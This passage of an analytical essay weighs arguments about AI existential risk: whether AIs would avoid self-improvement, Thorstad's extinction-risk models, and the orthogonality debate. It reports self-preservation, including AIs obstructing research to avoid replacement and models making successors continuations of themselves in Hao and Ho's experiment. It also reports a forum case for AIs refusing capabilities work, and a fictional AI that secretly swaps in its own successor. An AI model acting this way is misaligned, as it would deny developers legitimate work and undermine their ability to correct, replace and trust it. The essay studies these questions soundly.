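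Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar choice for two companies or countries, and the model also works for two AIs. Each player gains 1 by starting a process of self-improvement, and each process does expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. With *r* at ¾, the players face a prisoner's dilemma in which both start and each ends up with −½, instead of the 0 each would get if neither started. With *r* at 1½, neither has any reason to start.

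But the damage may not add up. Perhaps such processes always end in disaster or never do, so that a second one makes no difference to the risk. With *r* at 1½, a player's payoffs are then:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | −½ | −½ |
| **You hold back** | −1½ | 0 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Salib had suggested in a footnote that AI development might be one. Two AIs in a stag hunt could both hold back, but only if each had good reason to expect the other to. An AI at one company may know little about what a rival's AI is doing.

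Salib's argument works only if AIs have reason to fear improvement, AIs that recognize this are more likely than ones that don't, and they can resist together. By the rule about uncertainties, someone who is 80 percent sure of each of these three steps, and thinks they are enough for the conclusion, can consistently be as little as 40 percent sure of it. Salib claims only that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" if all three steps hold.

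### Is an AI better placed than its makers?

In 2023 a shorter version of the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and readers objected that an AI could become more capable without changing its goals. One wrote that a human mind running on a computer would happily accept faster processors or a built-in search engine, and might then become clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe. Another suggested that an AI could improve its models of the world, run more copies of itself, and use narrow AIs for particular jobs.

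Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk and that the essay should define self-improvement. Salib proposed counting only improvements that could plausibly change the AI's goals in unplanned ways, and doubted that the safer kinds would transform an AI's abilities. This definition protects the argument but makes it less reassuring, because an AI might avoid every improvement it covers and still become much faster and more numerous. The pessimists' case requires only that the AI become more capable than people can handle, and neither side offered evidence on how much the safer improvements could increase its abilities.

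Other critics doubted that alignment is as hard for an AI as for its makers. They argued that an AI would start from something very like itself, whereas we are trying to align something alien to us. It could experiment on copies and delete them after each task, or change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had drifted would not want to restore the old version. It would have to foresee the drift, and Salib doubted that it could without being able to read its own parameters. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI built with today's methods might get around this problem by working out how to build a much more comprehensible AI.

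The AI's best option seems to be to improve itself in small steps, since a copy only slightly cleverer than the original would struggle to fool it. But people could also improve AIs in small steps and check each one. A pessimist who thinks this would work for AIs but fail for us has to identify some advantage that AIs have, such as having minds similar to the ones they are checking or being able to experiment easily on copies.

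An AI's goals might also be simpler than ours. Writing down what a paperclip maker wants is much easier than writing down what humanity wants. But even if the goal is written down perfectly, a trained successor might learn a different one, as in Salib's example of bending and casting.

Or the AI might have no well-defined set of goals to protect. People study, meditate and take medication, knowing that these may change what they care about, and few of them regard that as a disaster. An AI might be equally willing to let its goals change. But this reply weakens the pessimists' case, because an AI that doesn't mind its goals changing has less reason to resist when people try to change them. A pessimist could answer that an AI might accept changes it chooses and still resist changes imposed on it, just as people who welcome education object to brainwashing.

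Another, simpler objection is that, on the pessimists' own account, people are building dangerous AI even though many of them understand the danger. If knowing the risk doesn't stop people, it may not stop AIs from improving themselves either.

### When standing still is worse

Even an AI that fully understands the risk might decide to take it. Suppose that by the AI's own standards, holding back is worth 10, an aligned successor is worth 100 and a misaligned one is worth 0. If the AI gives itself a 30 percent chance of aligning the successor, going ahead is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, three times as much as holding back. With these values, going ahead is worth more on average than holding back whenever the chance is above 10 percent.

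In general, let *R* be the value of holding back, *S* the value of an aligned successor and *M* the value of a misaligned one, with *S* greater than *M*. An AI that maximizes expected value goes ahead if its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* > (*R* − *M*) / (*S* − *M*).

An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips, and could fill other solar systems with factories if all went well, would have an enormous *S*. It might build a successor even if the chance of success were one in a million. An AI with a limited goal would be more careful. If *S* were only 12, it would need a chance of success above 83 percent.

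People have more to lose than the AI does. If they value the present world at 90 on the same scale, they should want at least a 90 percent chance of success before building a superintelligence. So a pessimist can consistently say that people should hold back and that an AI would not, even if both have the same chance of solving the same technical problem.

Salib could answer that, besides improving itself now or never, the AI could wait until it had solved alignment and then do it safely. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of lasting that long and gets nothing if people shut it down first. Waiting is then worth 50, which is more than the gamble, but it becomes the worse choice if the chance of lasting falls below 30 percent. Salib points out that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is also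 a reason against waiting, so how long an AI could reasonably wait would depend partly on how soon its makers planned to replace it.

### Assigned work and an AI's own choices

When Salib's paper came out in 2024, leading models could explain the argument for AI risk but were not very good at AI research. They have since become much better at it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that their models have helped to develop themselves, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

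People still choose the goals, and Anthropic says AI cannot yet design its successor by itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60 percent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

AI capabilities show no sign of a plateau. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven. But this doesn't refute Salib, who predicted a plateau only if AIs could influence whether they were improved. Claude writes training code because engineers ask it to, which is different from an agent deciding whether a stronger successor would serve its own goals. Salib's argument excluded AI tools that people use to improve AI, though he called them a serious danger.

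The distinction makes Salib's argument easier to defend but less effective against the pessimists' case. It applies mainly to AIs that improve themselves for their own ends, while the evidence from AI companies supports the version of the premise in which developers drive the improvement. If companies can tell their AIs to build better ones, AI could improve very quickly without any AI wanting it to.

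That could change if AIs began to refuse. The forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that they should, because speeding up AI before anyone can reliably align it would be a mistake for AIs too, unless they value speed for its own sake. Anthropic mentions the possibility that future models will be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they can't solve alignment. Current systems seem willing to do the work. Using an ordinary account, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch. It did so without further help, then worked on improving the result when asked. However, the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so even on Salib's account it posed no threat to that AI.

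Hao and Ho (2026) ran a more relevant experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five language models on statements about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. Different versions learned that "I" meant their parameters, their running process, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. The statements expressed no wishes. Hao and Ho then asked each version how to set up a more capable successor that would replace it.

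The original models left the successor under the human operator's control 96 percent of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 percent of the time. In another scenario, where the model had no backup, versions that identified with their goal chose to give the successor that goal in 98 percent of answers.

So models can come to act, at least in hypothetical multiple-choice questions, as if they care whether a successor carries on their goals. For Salib's argument to hold, AIs must care about this and also hold back when they doubt they can achieve it. The successor scenarios don't test whether they hold back, because the models can't refuse to build a successor and have no reason to doubt that the chosen setup will work. A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also leaves out refusal, since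 the model must choose between building a successor that follows the official specification and building one that secretly keeps the model's own values. A better test would vary the stated chance of failing to pass on goals and record when models decline to go ahead.

### How the pessimists replied

Those who pointed to safe upgrades denied that an AI would avoid improving itself just because alignment is hard, since it can become more capable while protecting its goals. Others added a premise, either that an AI understands itself better than we understand it or that it gains little by holding back. Some conceded part of the argument, including the reader who imagined a mind on a computer, who accepted that needing to solve alignment might slow an AI down for a while.

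Yudkowsky and Soares also give up part of it in the fictional scenario in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where an AI called Sable behaves much as Salib predicts but is still dangerous. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable tries to improve itself and finds that further training would change its goals. It is not yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand, so it secretly replaces the company's next model with a version of its own and uses that version to gain influence over people.

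Yudkowsky was working on how AIs could trust their successors four years before Gans's paper, so the scenario isn't evidence that the critics changed his mind. Salib revised the draft to cover an AI that modifies itself instead of building a separate successor, but kept the conclusion. None of the pessimists in these exchanges said they had lowered their estimate of the risk.

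## Does a high estimate of extinction risk lower the value of reducing it?

Many people who worry about AI believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with AI as the largest source. Bostrom has argued that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million people.

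In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that a high estimate of existential risk usually lowers the value of reducing it, even though big dangers normally deserve more attention than small ones. The argument covers risk from every source. Thorstad accepts the ethics that the argument's targets tend to favour, on which future lives count and the best action is the one with the highest expected value. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), says the aim is "to meet the pessimist on her own turf".

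### Why the risk cancels out

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised and Tom Adamczewski set out at greater length. It assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, that humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct in every century, including this one, and that there is no more value after extinction.

Let *W* be the expected value of the future. To get any of it, humanity has to survive this century, which has probability 1 − *r*. Survival brings *v* for this century, followed by a future exactly like the one we started with, which is worth *W* again. So

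*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which gives *W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* + *W*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The cut therefore adds

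*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out because it has two opposite effects. When risk is high, cutting it by a given proportion is more likely to make the difference between survival and extinction, but there is less future to save, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. For example, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*. Cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 50*v*. Both cuts add 0.1*v* in expected value.

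Even removing this century's risk completely would add only *v*, the value of one century. That is a great deal, but most projects could at best remove a tiny fraction of the risk. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would add a trillionth of *v*, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

### When more risk makes things worse

A pessimist's higher estimate of extinction risk does not change the value of reducing that risk in the simple model, but it lowers the value in most of Thorstad's variations.

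One variation measures cuts in percentage points. Taking one point off a 20 percent risk adds 0.05*v*, while taking one off a 2 percent risk adds 0.5*v*. This comparison is a little unfair to pessimists, because the second cut halves the risk and would probably be much harder to achieve.

In another model, later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive and their lives will be better. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. With quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and with cubic growth a thousand times. Cubic growth might describe a civilization that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows how much value a 10 percent cut in this century's risk adds.

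| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* |

If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing extinction risk is worth more on any estimate of the risk. The increase is far larger on a low estimate, because growth puts most of the value in distant centuries that a high-risk world will probably never reach. Even at 20 percent risk per century, the future would be infinitely valuable if each century were worth at least 25 percent more than the last, forever. But Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

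Making the cut permanent doesn't help much either. Without growth, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century adds five ninths of *v*, and cutting it by nine tenths adds 45*v*.

### The time of perils

All these variations assume that the danger never passes, but many pessimists believe it will. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that civilizations that invent powerful technology either destroy themselves or "safely pass through the time of perils". The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

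Suppose the risk is 20 percent in this century and the next, and 0.1 percent in each century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it from 80 to 82 percent. Humanity then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century, so the chance of reaching the safe period rises by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. By the formula for *W*, the safe period is worth 999*v*. The cut therefore adds 0.016 × 999*v*, or 15.98*v*, plus about 0.04*v* for the two dangerous centuries. The total is about 16*v*, which is 160 times what the same cut adds in the simple model.

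Thorstad calculates how the result changes with the length of the dangerous period and the risk afterwards.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

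If the dangerous period is short enough, the hypothesis also restores the common-sense view that larger risks are more important to reduce. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth about 2*v* if the danger is 2 percent per century and 16*v* if it is 20 percent. If only this century is dangerous, doubling the risk doubles the value of the cut. With ten dangerous centuries, however, the value of the cut stops rising once the risk reaches about 10 percent per century, because humanity becomes too unlikely to survive all ten.

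*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for the research group Rethink Priorities, extends the model to many more cases. In one calculation, an action cuts the risk by one part in ten thousand for five years. With constant risk and no growth, this adds as much value as about four hours of the world as it is now. The time of perils hypothesis raises that to about three days. Cubic growth without the hypothesis gives four months, and the two together give about 55,000 years. The astronomical figure therefore requires a premise about growth as well as one about risk. The hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly right, though, since adding a second dangerous period later lowers these values by less than a fifth.

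### Why would the risk fall?

Pessimists usually say that risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Technology will probably keep improving, so by the same reasoning, risk could rise further. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect risk to fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser. Ord mentions virtues a whole civilization could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate how much unity could achieve. A government that cares only about its own citizens, who make up 5 percent of the world's population, would have twenty times as many people to protect if it cared about everyone. But cutting risk from 20 percent to 0.1 percent takes a 200-fold reduction. The comparison is loose, since a government that cares twenty times as much about a danger might reduce it by a factor larger or smaller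 than twenty, but it does show how large a change the hypothesis requires.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason in 2020. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety. In his model, risk can rise for centuries before falling towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can push asteroids away from the earth could also push them towards it. Finally, the model assumes that society spends its resources optimally. Pessimists complain that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, so this objection is another argument from their own premises.

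The remaining reason is that people might settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take over the earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the colonists would be safer from an engineered disease, because they would have sealed buildings and might have advance warning. That seems a fair point about pandemics, but Ord considers AI the largest risk.

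### Would superintelligence end the danger?

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to pessimists about AI, which is that a superintelligence might protect people from all other dangers if it does what they intend. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to Thorstad on the forum, suggested that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expected cheap detection and sterilization to protect people from biological weapons.

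A forum post called *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that superintelligence may be dangerous only once. The risk of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist, but people who survive the transition to superintelligence may not have to face it again. Superintelligence might also turn out to be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. On this view, a pessimist can consistently expect AI to be the greatest threat in history and later centuries to be safe.

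The post concedes that some risk may persist unless a friendly superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Another forum reader doubted that an AI would keep good values for millions of years, or could coordinate with AIs in distant colonies that had different values. The argument also works better for pessimists who hope to survive by getting superintelligence aligned, since they can expect its help afterwards. Those who hope that governments will ban it have to explain how the ban will stay in force for centuries, because the technology would remain possible and the period of danger might be long.

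If safe AI did not control the other risks, making AI safe would be worth much less. Thorstad (2023) shows this effect in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, using an estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion on protection from biological catastrophes. In one version of the original estimate, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 percent per century and the spending affects only the biological part, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000.

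### How much confidence does the argument need?

The 2022 paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and the 2023 paper calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that neither judgment is enough to defeat the case for astronomical value. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the stakes are in the other 99 percent of cases.

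Whether 1 percent is enough depends on how safe the later centuries would be. Suppose someone gives 1 percent credence to a two-century time of perils and 99 percent to the simple model. If risk later falls to 0.1 percent per century, a 10 percent cut now is worth 0.01 × 16*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v*, or about 0.26*v*, which is not astronomical. If risk later falls to one in a million per century, the same credence makes the cut worth about 160*v*. But that is a much bolder prediction, and giving it 1 percent credence is harder to justify.

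Thorstad made a similar point in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). The version of the hypothesis that yields enormous values requires that risk is now 10 to 20 percent, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps ten thousand or more, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1 percent, or even near one in a hundred thousand. He compares it to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, which nobody would give a probability of 1 percent just because it would matter a lot if it were true.

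Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that endless carols are far less credible than a time of perils, and that the 1 percent was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. In a later exchange, Thorstad explained that he gives no probability for the hypothesis in his academic papers because their arguments don't support a particular number, and that readers should decide for themselves how weak the case for it is.

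Yetter-Chappell is right that a hypothesis can determine what a person should do even if it is probably false. Most people who fasten a seat belt do not expect to crash. But pessimists still need a reason for whatever credence they choose. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5 or 10 percent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should not be 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called the figure a subjective judgement but said 0.5 percent seemed too low.

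The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), relies instead on the possible size of the future. If there is a 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. Thorstad replies that defenders of astronomical value repeatedly use low probabilities in this way to deal with doubts about population growth, ethics and how to make decisions. Each use divides the expected value by a large number, and enough of these divisions would make even 10⁵² small.

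Other readers objected that nobody knows the risk, so the model should not use a single constant rate. If humanity survives the next seventy-nine centuries, that will be evidence that the risk was lower than pessimists had thought. This uncertainty greatly affects the value of the future. If there is an even chance that the risk is 20 percent forever or 0.1 percent forever, the future is worth about 500*v* on average, compared with only about 9*v* if the risk were certainly about 10 percent, midway between the two.

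But this uncertainty does not raise the value of a proportional cut. A 10 percent cut adds 0.1*v* whether the risk is always high or always low, so it adds 0.1*v* on average. The cut removes more risk when the risk is high, but the expected future is then correspondingly shorter. To give the cut a higher value, pessimists need some probability that the world is dangerous now and will be safe later. A steady decline in risk would also raise the value if it were fast enough, but Thorstad answers that this is much the same hypothesis and needs its own justification.

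### What the critique leaves standing

The critique doesn't weaken the case for protecting people who are alive now. Someone who thinks that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing all eight billion of them should expect a 10 percent cut in that risk to save 160 million lives. At a risk of 2 percent, the same proportional cut would save 16 million. The benefit to present people grows with the risk, so a pessimist has more reason to act than an optimist. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for present people alone, and that the paper does little to challenge those efforts.

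Thorstad's real target is the claim that reducing existential risk matters far more than anything else, such as fighting poverty or disease. That claim affects how people spend money. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, observed that charities and funders had chosen to work on AI partly because of arguments about the far future, and asked whether any of them had answered Thorstad. Philip Trammell replied that every important argument in Thorstad's papers had been refuted before Thorstad wrote it.

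Sagan had described the time of perils decades earlier, and Ord had both devised the simple model and argued that humanity could pass through its present danger to safety, so Thorstad did not catch them in a contradiction. His paper showed how much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on the premise that the danger will pass. In a summary for an Oxford blog, Thorstad wrote that without this premise, people who raise alarm about existential risk and people who play it down may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". A pessimist who wants to show that reducing the risk has astronomical value therefore has to argue that the danger will pass, not just that it is great.

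Most of the replies relied on the added premise that the danger will pass, though Ord already held it. Yetter-Chappell instead denied that doubting this premise leads to the result. None of these critics said they had given up either original belief, but one reader of Thorstad's first forum post wrote that the post had made astronomical value seem less likely.

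## Does the case for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Salib and Thorstad each argued that one of the pessimists' beliefs counts against another. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept two of the pessimists' premises but argue that they cannot be combined, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. An example of this fault, called equivocation, is the argument that a feather is light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise sounds true, but no single meaning of "light" makes both true.

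Müller and Cannon, both philosophers, reconstruct the case for AI risk like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. In the first, superintelligence is human intelligence, only more of it. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this *general* intelligence and think it includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. In the second premise, intelligence is skill at finding means to a given end, which they call *instrumental* intelligence. Marking the two senses with *g* and *i*, the premises become:

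1. People could realistically build superintelligent*g* AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence*i* can go with any goals.

They think both are true, but the conclusion no longer follows. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then cover only the instrumental part, and the rest might still affect an AI's goals.

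### One sense for both premises

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and a mind that outdoes people at nearly everything should be able to question its goals too.

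If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the claim about losing control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it considers only the game. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would win more often with more computing power, and that it cannot win if someone turns it off. That machine would be dangerous, but only because it can think about things outside chess. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who also has to decide which battles are worth fighting. They ask why a machine that can think like a general would not also question its own goal.

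They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to win at Go. The pessimists' story seems to require it to have some thoughts but not others.

| Thoughts it must have | Thoughts it must not have |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent. | Winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if I am turned off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
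| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. |

A pessimist could explain the difference by saying that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover a better one by reflecting. Müller and Cannon reply that extinction would then be a "risk" only by the pessimist's own ethics, and that nobody who makes the standard argument has stated or defended this assumption. Or a pessimist could say that the AI might see that its goal is wrong and have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it needs a substantial defence. Most of the replies they received amount to one.

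### Better by what standard?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who commented on a draft of Müller and Cannon's paper, disputes their distinction. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that all intelligence is instrumental, since any mental ability, including skill at ethics, can serve some goal.

Müller and Cannon list four ways an intelligent AI might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, be able to reflect on it but never do so, reflect on it but never revise it, or revise it but not act on the new one. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything people can. He rules out the last because an AI's goal is whatever its actions aim at. He expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goal sometimes but hardly ever change it.

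Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a mistake. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found, and the paperclip maker too, unless the paperclip maker adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

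Häggström also answers the question about AlphaGo+++. A thought can be accessible to an AI in the sense that the AI can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the AI can conclude that it is true. Every thought in the table is accessible in the weaker sense. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less accessible in the stronger sense. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the AI can agree that killing everyone is bad and reply, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games".

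### An agent that understands and is not moved

Suppose an AI expects to win a million games of Go if it leaves people alone, and two million if it kills them and takes their computers. A philosopher tells it that people can suffer, that causing great suffering for the sake of a game is wrong, and that killing them would therefore be wrong. The AI can check the reasoning, think of the best objections and predict whom the argument will persuade. These abilities help it deal with people, who act on moral arguments. But it chooses the plan with more expected wins, and the philosopher's argument doesn't change how many wins it expects from either plan. Evidence that people would shut it down before it could kill them might change its choice.

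This example suggests that both premises are true if "intelligence" means the ability to find out facts, including what people mean by right and wrong, and to predict the effects of one's actions. An AI with enough of this ability could look beyond the Go board and escape human control, but the ability would not give it a goal.

But the example assumes that the AI's goal is fixed, which is part of what Müller and Cannon question. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

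Häggström also says that his reply would fail only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but won't give it a probability of zero. If its probability is *t*, and the risk of catastrophe without it is *q*, the overall risk is at least (1 − *t*)*q*. With *t* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.1, the overall risk is at least 7 percent. Even if the Tall Order holds, people might not be safe, since it might be morally better to replace them with something happier.

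In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that even the Tall Order would be enough. Dung considers the strict view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motive to avoid it. Philosophers who hold this view accept that an ethics professor could write excellent papers without caring about behaving well, but they deny that the professor's moral judgements would be genuine. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence called killing wrong and then killed everyone, the strict view would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

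### Müller's answers on the forum

Cannon posted the paper for criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many pessimists write, and Müller answered readers there under the name VCM. In the thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape control, whereas in the reconstruction it *would*. Müller confirmed that he and Cannon had meant "definitely" and conceded that the argument might not need this, in which case it "has a different shape".

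Müller also wrote that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis says an AI cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better. Another reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. A third, who believes in objective moral truths, said that an AI could know that making paperclips was wrong and still make them, because the thesis is about goals, not beliefs.

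Other readers doubted that reflection leads everyone to the same goals. Hitler, the mathematician Andrew Wiles and a Buddhist seeking nirvana were all generally intelligent, and each pursued a very different goal for years. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become more intelligent without either changing sides. Müller said that he and Cannon perhaps assume that the results of reflection are "not random", and acknowledged that they have no theory of goals. Even if reflection led all AIs to one goal, that goal might not be good for people. One reader suggested that AIs might come to see humans as evil beings who had enslaved them.

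### Too clever to be so stupid

The more popular version of the charge is that pessimists imagine a machine that is both a genius and a fool. A standard example is an AI that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require engineers who can build an all-powerful AI but give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. For Pinker, working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

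Loosemore makes a similar complaint in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* and quotes an earlier one by Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

The standard reply is that the machine would understand but not care. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum thread about Loosemore's essay, explains that Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to people's protests and know that its programmers consider its goal a mistake. He expects it to carry on anyway, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

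Pinker accepts the distinction behind this reply. He writes in the same essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", in answer to people who fear that clever machines will want to rule us. If so, understanding an instruction is not the same as wanting to follow it. Pessimists can therefore answer this part of Pinker's argument from his own premise. They still need a separate answer to his point about the engineers, who could test the AI and try to give it the goal of doing what they mean.

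Pessimists usually answer that engineers have to set an AI's goal before it is clever enough to understand what they mean. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the AI may later understand the mistake perfectly but still have no reason to correct it. This answer fits an AI with a hand-written goal better than it fits language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions.

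Loosemore proposes that an AI should check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the AI would not have to check with them before doing that. That is a fair question, but the check works only if the AI recognizes that the rewiring needs permission and wants an honest answer, not just a "yes". Whether engineers can build such an AI depends on how hard alignment is. The pessimists' scenario is therefore coherent, though it might be unlikely.

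In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), repeating that most scenarios of doom are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maker. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity of power. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument relies only on this everyday sense of the word. This answers Pinker's objection well, but it doesn't settle what goals a more intelligent machine would have. Pinker published another essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in November.

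### Possible or likely?

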